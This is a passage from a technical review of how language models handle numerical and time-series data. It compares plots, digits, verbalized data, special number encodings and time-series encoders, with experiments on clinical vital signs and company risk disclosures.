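A plot shows the model the whole shape of the series at once. It also takes few tokens. GPT-4o used about 1,400 tokens for an image of 5,400 by 1,800 pixels, however many readings the image showed.

Using fewer tokens makes the plot less precise. If 1,400 tokens cover the image, each one represents a square of about 83 by 83 pixels. That square covers 4.6 units on a vertical axis running from 100 to 200, and 22 minutes on a horizontal axis covering a day. A token can carry only some of the detail inside its square. Si and colleagues warn that models that read plots may not be able to distinguish 150.1 from 150.01 on that scale, and report that their own model, trained on plots, sometimes named a neighbouring time instead of the right one. *From Consistency to Complementarity* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off, with digits better for exact values and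 plots better for trends and cycles, and combines the two.

The advantage of plots is also less general than the table suggests. In *From Recognition to Understanding*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 read digits and a related model, Qwen2.5-VL, read plots. Before training on the task, results were better with plots for patterns, context and prediction, and better with digits for multi-step inference and decisions. After training, results were better with digits in nine of ten comparisons. The models differed as well as the format, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't read digits. Yin and colleagues found that adding plots to digits substantially improved the answers, which suggests that each format helps in ways the other doesn't.

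### Which input does a trained forecaster neglect?

Some time series are hard to interpret without accompanying text. Si and colleagues ran four conventional anomaly detectors on their monitoring cases, and the detectors chose the right action only 21 to 36% of the time. They had no access to the written rules, so they raised alarms about unusual but harmless changes, such as a fall in network delay.

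Developers have therefore built forecasters that take both a series and a text, but they disagree about which input these models underweight. Zhou, Schöner and colleagues (2025) argue in *BALM-TSF* that a language model given both pays more attention to the text because it learns mostly from prose. When a design encodes the two separately, their vectors can also differ in scale. In their example, the components of the text vectors had a standard deviation of 1.35 and those of the series vectors 0.79, so the text may have more effect on training. To correct this, they multiply the text vectors by 0.79/1.35, or about 0.59, and then train the model to match each text with its own series.

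The larger scale of the text vectors is weak evidence that they dominate, because later layers can learn to shrink them or enlarge the others. The "text" in BALM-TSF is also a summary of the same series, a template that gives its minimum, maximum, median, trend and strongest cycles. A forecaster that gave more weight to this text would be favouring one version of the data over another.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Text Actually Help?*, found the opposite failure, which they call text collapse. They examined two systems, MM-TSFlib and TaTS, that join a numerical forecaster to a language model that encodes reports about the same period. The text branch produced nearly the same output whatever the report contained, as measured by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the output varies from one text to the next. Output that varies in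 only one direction could still carry a useful signal, such as "worse than usual". A more direct test was to remove the text, which hardly changed the forecasts in several domains.

Better accuracy alone does not show that a forecaster uses the content of text reports. On environmental data, TaTS cut the squared error of one numerical forecaster from 0.552 to 0.287, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gains to the extra components that come with the text branch. A fair control would be to give the system the wrong report and check whether the error rises.

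The proposed explanation for the collapse is that recent values already predict the next ones well, so training mainly adjusts the numerical part of the model, where changes reduce the error fastest. In one domain, the training signal reaching the text branch of MM-TSFlib fell to about a hundredth of that reaching the numerical branch within 500 steps and stayed there.

To prevent this, they give the text branch a job that the numbers can't do:

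residual = actual value − forecast from the numbers alone

Suppose the forecast for the patient's next heart rate is 127, but a nurse has given a drug that slows the heart, and the actual rate is 105. The residual, the actual rate minus the forecast, is −22. A model could predict this drop from a note about the drug, but not from the earlier readings. The text branch learns to predict the slow drifts and sudden jumps in the residual, and ignores the rapid fluctuations that no report could explain. With this change, the system had lower squared error than the numerical forecaster alone in 35 of 36 comparisons, and matched or beat both older systems in 32.

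The two accounts concern different designs, so both could be right. Zhou and colleagues mainly criticize forecasters like Time-LLM, which pass the series through a language model trained on text. Tan and colleagues' results fit that criticism, since Time-LLM did better when a simpler component replaced the language model. In the systems with text collapse, the forecast comes mainly from a network trained on the numbers. The type of output also matters. A model can predict the next value of a series most easily from earlier values, but a written answer from the surrounding words. This is why *TimeSense* found that training on text answers did little to make a model attend to the series.

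A model can ignore the text and still score well on some benchmarks. The best of the published results on MUSE is from Chronos-2, a purely numerical forecaster, with an error of 0.73 relative to the naive forecast. Aurora, which also uses text, has an error of 0.90. Dai and colleagues reduced the error to 0.69 by using text and related series to correct Chronos-2's predictions, but their model also had additional training, so the text may not account for all of the improvement. Context is Key, a benchmark that Williams and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by using only forecasting problems that require the text, so a forecaster that ignores the text should get them wrong.

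Prompted language models have no separate text branch to collapse, but they don't necessarily use the text well. Liu and colleagues also gave their eight models the forecast from TimesFM-2.5 and asked them to revise it using the text. GPT-5 improved the forecast's score very slightly, from 0.788 to 0.783 (lower is better), while Gemini 3.1 Pro made it much worse, at 0.949. In another test, the researchers sampled five revisions of each forecast, and their figures imply that only 53% of the revisions were improvements.

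The small models in the conflict test by Carletti and colleagues followed a supplied forecast even when the readings clearly contradicted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, revised a forecast and made it worse. It may have given too much weight to the text, or it may have relied on its own reading of the digits. Repeating the revisions with an irrelevant text would help show which.

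## Does putting the data into words help?

Putting data into words helps when it adds information the model couldn't easily work out. Just turning rows of figures into sentences changes little. Units, normal ranges and correct labels can help because they show what a value means. Summaries leave the model less to work out but can leave out the figure that matters. In Liu and Liu's experiments with company filings, briefly restating the relevant facts just before the question, with amounts still written as figures, greatly increased the facts' influence.

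Verbalizing can mean four different operations, shown here with the patient's heart rates from 10:00 to 14:00:

| Operation | What the model might receive |
| --- | --- |
| Rewriting a row as a sentence | "At 14:00, the heart rate was 118 beats per minute." |
| Labelling a value | "Heart rate: 118 (high)" |
| Summarizing a series | "The heart rate is rising moderately." |
| Restating selected figures | "Heart rate 118, up from 88 four hours ago", just before the question |

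### What "rising moderately" leaves out

Suppose a second patient's heart rate goes from 60 to 66, 73, 81 and 90. It climbs in the same steps as the first patient's 88, 94, 101, 109 and 118, so a program that describes trends would call both "rising moderately". If the ward calls a doctor whenever a rate passes 100, the first patient needed one at 12:00 and the second doesn't need one, which is clear from the readings but not from the description.

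This is an example of the data processing inequality, a rule of information theory. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write it as

I(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

where *X* is the data, *Y* is what one wants to know, and *t* is any procedure for transforming the data. I is the mutual information, meaning how much one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If the two patients are equally likely, the readings provide one bit of information about whether to call a doctor, enough to settle a yes-or-no question. "Rising moderately" provides none.

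A writer who knows the question can add "and now above 100", as Carletti and colleagues did in the summaries for their conflict test. But that phrase isn't enough for a ward that uses a threshold of 110, because the patient could be at 105 or 118.

The inequality ignores how hard the information is to use. As Xu and colleagues point out, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but hardly anyone can use it. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to apply:

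usable information = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

The first term is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve without the data, and the second is the lowest with it. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability given to the true outcome. A model that couldn't compare a reading with 100 would give each patient a 50% chance of needing a doctor, a surprise of one bit, with or without the readings. If the text stated which side of 100 the rate was on, the model's surprise would fall to zero. That statement would add one bit of usable information, even though the readings already contained the same fact.

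A description computed from the data can help only with inferences the model can't make reliably by itself. If the description replaces the data, it can also remove information the model needs. Including both avoids that loss.

### Rows as sentences

To test plain rewriting, Nguyen and colleagues put the same vital signs into sentences from a single fixed template, as well as into the JSON-like layout and the realistic clinical notes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

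| Model | Comparison: JSON-like | Comparison: sentences | Comparison: notes | Counting: JSON-like | Counting: sentences | Counting: notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 72.2 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 94.3 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 82.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.7 | 95.0 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 32.1 | 25.5 | 15.9 | 29.9 | 20.9 |

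Template sentences helped Llama-3.1-8B a lot but made little difference to most of the stronger models, so prose alone doesn't explain the stronger models' losses on clinical notes. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the template, abbreviations such as "HR" and missing units caused most of the additional counting errors, while changing the punctuation or order hardly mattered. Some of the loss on clinical notes may come from errors in the notes, since a manual check found that only 96% of the note-style records reproduced the values correctly.

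Rewriting data as sentences can also change how a model answers without improving its judgement. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026) asked three models to predict deaths among heart-failure patients. From the raw variables, Mistral predicted survival for everyone and had an F1 score of 0 on a scale of 0 to 100. With template sentences, it scored 19.4, while Qwen's and MedGemma's scores fell slightly. All three then flagged 88 to 97% of the patients who died, but only about 11% of the patients they flagged died. This suggests that they flagged nearly everyone, so Mistral may just have switched from predicting survival for everyone to predicting death for nearly everyone.

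More elaborate prose can be worse than a template. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (Blier-Wong and Kusmenko, 2026) describes an earlier study, TabLLM, that compared nine ways of writing table rows as text. Simple sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" consistently did better than prose written by GPT-3, which sometimes contained false information. The best format also depends on the model. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 models on health records and found that JSON consistently helped the open-source models, while other formats suited the large proprietary models and the smaller ones.

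### Units, ranges and labels

A label such as "high" can add information that isn't in the data, because whoever assigns it has to know what counts as high. *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction* (2024) added units and normal ranges to laboratory values before asking a model to predict deaths in hospital. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranked the patients, rose by 19% and 13% in relative terms on two sets of records. Part of the benefit may be that the model gave usable predictions more often, since it failed to give one in around 70% of cases without this context and under 10% with it.

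Descriptive column names and text values also improve predictions. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) hid the meaning of the columns in nine datasets and replaced text values, such as "male" and "female", with codes. Restoring the column names raised R², the share of variation that the predictions explained, by 0.274, and restoring the text values raised it by a further 0.214. These gains came from knowledge the model could apply once the names and values identified what the data described.

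Labels also discard detail. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) labels a value "elevated" if it is up to 30% above the normal range and "critically elevated" beyond that. Its normal range for heart rate is 60 to 100, so the patient's last three readings (101, 109 and 118) are all "elevated". The labels alone would show a model the change at 12:00 but not the continued rise.

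The choice of comparison can even reverse a label. In one format that Blier-Wong and Kusmenko tested, an area with 1,020 people per square kilometre is "well above the national average". But the same area is below the average across their insurance records, 1,792, which they used as the reference point in another format.

Some systems both label results and select which ones to include. *CURENet* (Dao, Phan and colleagues, 2025) converted only abnormal laboratory results into sentences for a model that predicts chronic diseases. If such a model gives those results more weight, the reason could be the sentences, the word "abnormal" or the absence of normal results. The model also can't distinguish a normal result from a test that nobody ordered.

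### Summaries of a whole record

*Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that summaries help. A language model summarized 48 hours of intensive-care measurements, an embedding model turned the summary into a vector, and a separately trained predictor made its predictions from the vector. Across three hospital datasets, this method was best or tied for best on 13 of 15 tasks, including forecasting vital signs and predicting death. It was also best or tied on all ten tasks in which the predictor was trained on one hospital's records and tested on another's. Ji and colleagues suggest that summaries help by describing patients in common terms when hospitals use different names, units and measurement schedules.

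Summaries can evidently keep much of the information that matters. But the trained predictor made the final prediction, so the result doesn't show that a language model would give the data more weight when it is put into words. Most of the competing methods also used quite different networks, so wording wasn't the only difference.

The summarizer can make the same mistakes as a model that answers directly. In a case study in *TS-Reasoner* (2025), a model describing a series from its digits noticed local wiggles and noise but missed the overall cycle, which descriptions made from a plot captured. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), a model explaining a cancer patient's laboratory results left out a very high lactate level, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. A second model that read only this explanation could not recover the missing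 value.

A summary can also report correct figures but leave out how they are related. *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose revenue rose by $25.7 million, of which $14.1 million came from higher net interest income. A model's direct summary gave the total rise and the level of net interest income, $634.3 million, but left out the $14.1 million increase, so a reader couldn't tell what had caused more than half of the growth.

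### Restating the risk before the decision

Liu and Liu tested whether changing how a model receives a filing could restore the influence of a risk disclosure on the model's decision. The table shows this influence for their main model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, again in percentage points of sell probability.

| What the model had when deciding | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Companies with a positive effect at 128,000 |
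| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The filing | 3.2 | 0.4 | 8 of 12 |
| Its own notes on each section, without the filing | −0.1 | −0.1 | 5 of 12 |
| The filing and a verbatim copy of the disclosure | 0.2 | 1.3 | 7 of 12 |
| The filing and its own answer to a question about the risk | 12.6 | 8.5 | 12 of 12 |

The notes removed the disclosure's influence even when the whole filing fitted into one section. Liu and Liu found that the model tended to copy revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each section until it reached the length limit. The disclosure was missing from all 24 sets of notes on short filings and 21 of 24 on long ones. Liu and Liu also inserted the disclosures into twelve complete annual reports, and the notes omitted every one. Where the disclosure was missing, the decision stage never received it and so couldn't have underweighted it. A longer limit or a better instruction might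 have kept it in the notes.

The method that worked was to ask the model for the filing's information on the specific risk, including the amounts and current status, and then put its answer before the investment question while keeping the filing in the context. In the twelve complete annual reports, this raised the disclosure's influence from −0.4 to 4.3 points.

Liu and Liu varied the length of reasoning in only one model, Qwen3.8-max, and longer reasoning didn't help. At 128,000 tokens, none of the three levels of reasoning effort increased the disclosure's effect on the stated default risk. At 2,000 tokens, reasoning reduced that effect from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9. This may not have made the judgement worse, because the model might have found good reasons to give the disclosure less weight rather than lost track of the risk.

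### Wording, selection or position?

To find out why the restatement worked, Liu and Liu tested each of five texts just before the decision. This time they put the unrelated material after the filing, which reduced the effect of the model's own answer in long contexts from 8.5 points to 5.5.

| Text before the decision | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own answer about the risk | 11.3 | 5.5 |
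| An answer by the researchers in the same form | 15.1 | 5.6 |
| An answer by a less capable model | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| The passage, copied out by the model | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| The passage, pasted in by the researchers | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Position alone can't explain the gain, because all five texts were in the same position. Selecting the right passage wasn't enough either, since the pasted passage contained the same facts and had almost no effect. The model also didn't need to write the answer itself. The remaining explanation is the form of the answer, which was compact, structured and focused on the risk. These features varied together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

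The comparison with neutral filings may also have inflated the effect. The model answered the same question about those filings and presumably said they mentioned no risk, since it never reported a risk that wasn't there. The 8.5 points would then measure the difference between stating that the filing discloses a risk and stating that it mentions none. That could explain why the restatement quadrupled the disclosure's influence even in short filings, where the model had no trouble using the disclosure. The restatement may also have made the model overweight the risk.

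In practice, choosing what to ask about is probably the hardest part. The researchers knew which risk they had inserted and asked about it by name. An analyst who doesn't know that a loan covenant is close to being breached won't know to ask, and the generic notes show that a model can easily miss such a fact without a specific question. For the patient, asking "What has the heart rate done since 10:00?" would help only if someone already suspected that the heart rate mattered.

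The experiment also gives little support for replacing figures with words, because the restatement included the amounts and Liu and Liu didn't test a version without them.

### Who writes the words?

Whoever puts the data into words has to decide whether a rise is "moderate" or a value "high", and a model may then rely on that judgement instead of the data. *LLMs for clinical risk prediction* (2024) reports that its model tended to give text more weight than tables. A description could gain influence over a model like that, or like Llama and Mistral in the conflict test, whether or not it was right. A wrong description could do more harm if it comes last, as it does when the data is restated before the question.

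A wrong label can reverse the meaning of data, as it does in the well-known UCI Heart Disease dataset. The dataset gives each patient's type of chest pain as a code from 1 to 4. The documentation defines 1 as typical angina, the classic pain of heart disease, and 4 as no symptoms. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) shows that the codes are actually in the reverse order. At three of the four hospitals, 93 to 96% of the patients coded 4 had all three defining features of angina.

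Pattabhi described each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain in words to three small language models, and asked them whether the patient had coronary artery disease. The table shows the AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Documented (wrong) label | Chest pain left out | Corrected label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.637 | 0.789 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.542 | 0.626 | 0.779 |
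| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.673 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

The correct words helped every model considerably. With the wrong words, Qwen and Llama did worse than with no information about chest pain. For patients coded 4, Llama's average risk estimate was 29% with the corrected label and 2% with the wrong, documented one. Qwen and Phi gave every patient almost no chance of disease, so their scores reflect only how they ranked very small probabilities.

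Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, made identical predictions with either set of labels because it learned from the patients' outcomes how to weigh each code. The language models had no outcomes to learn from and relied on information about angina from their training, so the correct label improved their predictions and the wrong one made them worse.

People made the same mistake. Pattabhi examined 32 papers that stated how a type of chest pain related to heart disease in these data. Twenty-five stated a direction inconsistent with the corrected labels, and nine gave a medical explanation for a pattern that the documentation error had created.

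The wrong label did less damage when the models also had the patient's other measurements. With all 13 variables, it lowered Qwen's AUC from 0.861 to 0.844 and Phi's from 0.856 to 0.855. Llama's fell from 0.589 to 0.512, but Llama had done poorly even with the correct label.

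## Do special number encodings and time-series encoders help?

Special number encodings and time-series encoders help small models read numbers and calculate with them, sometimes by a wide margin. We don't know whether they change how much weight a model gives a number, because none of the studies of these designs paired numbers with a sentence that contradicted them. A number encoding replaces the digits of each number with a single vector computed from its value, and a time-series encoder does something similar for a whole series.

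### Three ways to encode 118

An ordinary model learns a separate vector for each token, so the vectors for 118 and 119 need not be related. The three encodings in the table replace every number with the same token, [NUM], and compute that token's vector from the number's value.

| Encoding | What goes into the vector | A heart rate of 118 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xVal | one learned vector, multiplied by the scaled value | 1.18 × the vector, if all data are divided by 100 |
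| FoNE | the number's angle on circles of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on | 288°, 64.8°, 42.5° |
| BitTokens | the 64 bits that computers commonly use to store a decimal number | sign 0, exponent 10000000101, significand 11011 and 47 zeros |

FoNE represents a number as angles on several circles and records each angle as a sine and a cosine. These circles resemble the ones Levy and Geva found inside Llama. FoNE encodes decimals with circles that have shorter periods.

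BitTokens encodes a number as a vector of its sign, exponent and significand bits, with each bit written as −1 or 1. For example, 118 is +1.84375 × 2⁶. The sign bit is 0 because the number is positive, the exponent bits store 6 plus a fixed 1,023, and the significand bits store 0.84375. Kreitner and colleagues, who designed BitTokens, also include the bits of the reciprocal, 1/118, to make division easier. Without the reciprocal bits, a small model's division score fell from 0.995 to 0.351, where 1 is perfect.

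### The limited range of xVal

Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023) designed *xVal*, a number encoding for scientific data, where a small change in the input should usually cause a small change in the output. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to predict the next temperature at dozens of weather stations. With equal computing time, the model using xVal had a squared error of 1.51, compared with 1.85 to 73 for models using four encodings that wrote numbers as digits and exponents. Models using three of those four encodings sometimes predicted 0.1 when the true value was close to 1, because they combined the most common digits in the data with the most common exponent. xVal avoids this error because the model predicts the value directly.

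But xVal works only for a narrow range of values. It stores a number's value in the length of a vector, and transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length. The value still affects the vector's direction, but only because the vector also contains other information, such as the token's position. Suppose this other information adds one unit at right angles to the number vector. Without scaling, the vectors for 94 and 118 point in directions only 0.1 degrees apart. If both numbers are first divided by 100, the difference is 6.5 degrees.

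Kreitner and colleagues put xVal's usable range at −5 to 5. That is enough for temperatures, but a patient's record might contain a heart rate of 118 and a platelet count of 300,000. Scaling the platelet count down to 5 would shrink the heart rate to about 0.002. Golkar and colleagues offer a version of xVal with several number vectors, each sensitive to a different order of magnitude. It hardly reduced the error on the temperature data, but those data already had a narrow range.

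### Adding and multiplying with angles

A model can add two numbers in FoNE's format by adding their angles. On the circle of 10, 118 is at 288° and 94 is at 144°. The angles sum to 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position of 212. The same method works on every circle, without carrying.

Ordinary models also seem to learn wave patterns in their number vectors during pretraining and use them to add, according to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). Models trained from scratch added less accurately, but giving them the pretrained number vectors fixed this.

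Multiplication has no such shortcut. On the circle of 100, 118 is at 0.18 of a turn and 94 is at 0.94. Their product, 11,092, should be at 0.92, but 0.18 × 0.94 is 0.1692. To get 0.92, the model has to multiply this by 100 and drop the whole turns. This also magnifies errors, so being off by a thousandth of a turn in the position of 118 puts the product off by nearly a tenth of a turn. Kreitner and colleagues prove that a network multiplying in this format must in effect recover the digits, multiply them, carry, and convert the result back into angles.

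They also tried encoding the logarithm of each number, which makes multiplication easy but addition hard, and failed to build a system that switched between the two. With BitTokens, a model has direct access to every bit and can multiply by adding the exponents and multiplying the significands.

### The encodings in small models

Kreitner and colleagues compared the three encodings with ordinary digit tokens in the 117-million-parameter models described earlier. The table shows the percentage of exact answers. For the mean, it instead shows the average share of leading digits that were right.

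| Task | Single digits | Up to three digits | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition and subtraction | 96.2 | 92.6 | 0.2 | 76.7 | 97.7 |
| Multiplication | 78.4 | 29.0 | 3.0 | 16.4 | 97.8 |
| Division | 51.4 | 37.9 | 1.3 | 13.6 | 98.2 |
| Sorting | 95.5 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 99.8 |
| Choosing the right interval | 99.2 | 99.3 | 32.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Mean of two to five numbers | 96.5 | 97.6 | 6.0 | 44.4 | 53.4 |

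BitTokens also needed far fewer tokens. A sorting problem and its answer took about 21, compared with 118 for single digits.

The test was a poor match for xVal, which Golkar and colleagues designed for data on one scale. The test's numbers covered 29 powers of ten and had up to 15 significant digits. The researchers scaled them logarithmically to between −5 and 5, which put 94 and 118 at most 0.03 apart. So it isn't surprising that xVal reached only 32% on intervals, where guessing would give about 24%.

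The order of the training problems affected BitTokens even more than the single-digit model. When the problems no longer went from easy to hard, BitTokens' leading-digit score for multiplication fell from 0.99 to 0.39, and it lost its lead to the single-digit model, which scored 0.48.

Ordinary tokens did much better than BitTokens at calculating the mean. The researchers trained a separate model for this task because including it with the other tasks held back training on them. A model with digit tokens can work out the mean a few digits at a time as it writes, but a model with one token per number has to add and divide in a single round of computation. BitTokens' score of 53.4% still corresponds to about eight correct digits out of 15, far more than a nurse needs for an average heart rate. That score is an average, though, so some answers may have been badly wrong.

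Numbers close in value can also differ in many bits. 118 and 119 differ in one bit, but 127 and 128 differ in eight, ignoring the extra bits for the reciprocal. Kreitner and colleagues acknowledge this unevenness and found that the models could learn to handle it in arithmetic. They didn't test whether it makes a model's judgement change abruptly when a heart rate goes from 127 to 128.

### Adding an encoding to an existing model

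All these models learned their encoding from the start. Ni (2026) argues in the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that retrofitting an existing model is impractical because it has already learned to work with the vectors of digit tokens. Adding xVal would mean replacing the input vectors and the output step for numbers, and Ni compares the work this would take to pretraining.

Ni's survey wrongly cites Llama 3 as an example of switching to digit-level tokens, which it lists among the changes that must happen before pretraining. Llama 3 uses tokens of up to three digits, as Fu and colleagues confirm and Ni says elsewhere in the survey.

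Ni's cost estimate also looks too high for a model that only needs to read numbers in a new format. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) converts prices in a recommendation system into sines and cosines, then uses a small trained network to turn them into vectors the language model can read. Time-series encoders do much the same, sometimes with only a few thousand training steps. These systems don't have to change the model's output step, and a risk judgement doesn't require the model to write numbers in the new format.

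A program also has to find the numbers in the text before it can encode them, and Kreitner and colleagues' program doesn't recognize scientific notation as a single number. They also leave open how a model would choose the right precision for its answers. An encoding of the value alone can't distinguish 1.5 from 1.50, although the extra zero can indicate a more precise measurement.

Dutulescu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by keeping the digits. They put a number token before each number, so that "14 apples" becomes "[NUM] 14 apples", and a small network computes the token's vector from the number's value. In GPT-2 models trained from scratch on number problems, this raised the share of exact answers from 68.7% to 72.4%. The gain is much smaller than BitTokens' gain in multiplication, though the tests differed. Training took twice as much compute, because the model has to be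 trained to write numbers whose values haven't yet been determined. The team hasn't tried the method in a large pretrained model.

A better encoding doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a general procedure. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) attached a wave-based encoder to a language model as part of their work on addition. They examined six ways to help models add numbers longer than those in training. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but accuracy still collapsed beyond that range.

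### How a time-series encoder works

Most time-series encoders cut a series into short windows, called patches, and turn each patch into one vector. *MMTA* (2026) uses Chronos-2, an encoder trained by forecasting a large collection of series, with patches of 16 values. A small adapter converts the vectors to the size used by the language model Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes them as input alongside the vectors for the words. A day of heart rates at one reading a minute would become 90 vectors, instead of thousands of tokens if written as digits.

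At first, the language model cannot interpret these vectors. Developers align the vectors with the model by training on time-series questions with known answers, adjusting the encoder, the adapter or the language model until the answers are right. ChatTS was trained this way on artificial series of 64 to 1,024 values. A program generated each series, so it could also supply the correct trend, cycles and sudden changes. About 105,000 of the training examples cover such basic features.

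Patches make it harder to locate a single reading, because 16 minutes share one vector. CADE, the system in *Beyond Tokenization* (Wu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), therefore gives every reading its own vector. When a training series belongs to a named class, CADE also moves the average of the series' vectors towards the language model's vector for that name and away from its vectors for the names of other classes. This alignment raised accuracy at detecting anomalies from 83.5% to 86.3%, or 11 more correct answers out of 400, and made less difference on the other question types.

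CADE still depends on figures in the text, because it first subtracts each series' mean and divides by its standard deviation. This erases the difference between a patient whose heart rate rises from 88 to 118 and one whose rate rises from 60 to 90 in the same steps, since both series become −1.32, −0.75, −0.09, 0.66 and 1.50. To restore the difference, CADE's prompt states the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and median in ordinary digits. A model judging whether the heart rate passed 100 must rely on the text "maximum: 118", which it could misread or underweight like any other figure.

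The choice of encoder also matters. He and Li (2026), in *An Exploratory Study to Repurpose LLMs to a Unified Architecture*, placed five kinds of encoder in front of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B and trained them to classify time series. Only the Inception encoder did better with the language model than without it (74.2% compared with 71.2%). A convolutional network fell from 68.6% to 62.3% with the language model added. These are each model's best test scores during training, so they are somewhat inflated. Adding a language model often didn't help in Tan and colleagues' forecasting experiments either.

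### The same training with digits and with encoders

*Perceive, Solve, Reason* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful comparison of encoders with plain text. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B on the same three groups of data, which taught basic features such as trends, tasks such as forecasting, and reasoning about a series and its context. One version read the series as text. The pre-alignment version used an encoder and adapter with the language model frozen, and the post-alignment version trained an encoder and the language model together.

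| Training | Text | Pre-alignment | Post-alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% of the reasoning data, nothing else | 40.2% | 41.4% | 40.3% |
| All reasoning data, nothing else | 54.6% | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| All three groups, mixed together | 60.8% | 68.9% | 67.8% |
| All three groups, in order | 61.4% | 71.0% | 70.1% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that writing the time series as text lowers reasoning accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Post-alignment is the fairer comparison with the text version because both train the language model.

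The versions may not have answered the same questions. The paper attributes the text results to one set of reasoning questions, but the encoder results in this comparison match the averages on another. The encoders would probably have scored higher anyway, because on the set named for the text results, the fully trained encoder versions scored between 69% and 81% on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, compared with 61.4% for the text version.

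The encoders had almost no advantage over digits when the models trained on only 15% of the reasoning data. They led by at least 7 points when the models trained on all of the data, or trained on basic features and tasks first. An encoder evidently needs a lot of training before it works better than digits.

The length of the series probably contributed to the gap. In the set that the encoder results match, a question has on average about five series of 785 steps each, or nearly 4,000 values, which would take up many thousands of tokens as text. The result doesn't show that an encoder would help with a short list of numbers, such as five heart rates.

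The pre-alignment version, trained only on basic features, scored 0.80 out of 1 at identifying local patterns such as spikes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model without this training, scored 0.24 when given the series as digits and 0.42 when given a plot. On questions about the numerical details of a trend, however, GPT-4o scored 0.84 from digits, close to the encoder's 0.87. GPT-4o could therefore answer some questions about the whole series from digits, but it did poorly on questions about particular moments.

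### A small model against DeepSeek-V3.2

Wu and colleagues built CADE on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained it on 8,286 questions. They compared it with the same model trained on digits, and with DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger general-purpose model that received the numbers as digits and had no training on these tasks. They also tested an encoder whose first layer kept its random starting weights.

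| Task | Qwen3-0.6B, digits | Qwen3-0.6B, random first layer | CADE | DeepSeek-V3.2, digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting anomalies | 59.8% | 82.0% | 86.3% | 59.8% |
| Classification | 68.0% | 78.5% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| True or false | 67.8% | 75.5% | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| Multiple choice | 47.1% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 58.5% |
| Forecasts of the right length | 46.0% | 55.4% | 59.8% | 98.4% |

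CADE did much better than DeepSeek at detecting anomalies but worse on multiple-choice questions, which require more general knowledge. CADE had trained on about 1,400 examples of each task, which could have taught it the benchmark's definition of an anomaly. But the small model trained on digits had that advantage too and did no better than DeepSeek, so the way the series entered the model must have mattered.

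Wu and colleagues say the tokenizer is to blame because it splits numbers irregularly, for example 182.62 into "18", "2." and "62". Irregular splitting can't explain the small model's results, because Qwen3 almost certainly splits numbers into single digits. A more likely explanation is that, with few examples, a model learns more easily from one vector per reading than from a long string of digits. The random first layer did nearly as well as the trained one because a reading's value can still be recovered after it is multiplied by random weights, and the later layers were still trained.

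For numerical answers, the comparison is less informative. Many of CADE's answers had the wrong number of values, so the researchers compared errors only where both models got the length right. This left 221 of 379 forecasts and 288 of roughly 400 tasks of filling in missing values. On this subset, CADE's squared error was 4% lower than DeepSeek's for forecasts and 74% lower for missing values. DeepSeek rarely got the length wrong, so most of the excluded cases were ones where CADE had failed. The squared errors also weren't adjusted for scale, so a few series with large values could dominate them. In both tasks, CADE received the digits as well as the vectors, so the results don't show that vectors can replace digits.

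### Would a better reader resist the nurse's note?

A model that reads a time series more accurately may still weight it incorrectly. Like Liu and Liu's models with the company filings, a model with an encoder might describe the rise in heart rate perfectly and still follow the nurse's note. It could also overweight the series. The earlier attention measurements on ChatTS don't establish whether the model weights the series correctly.

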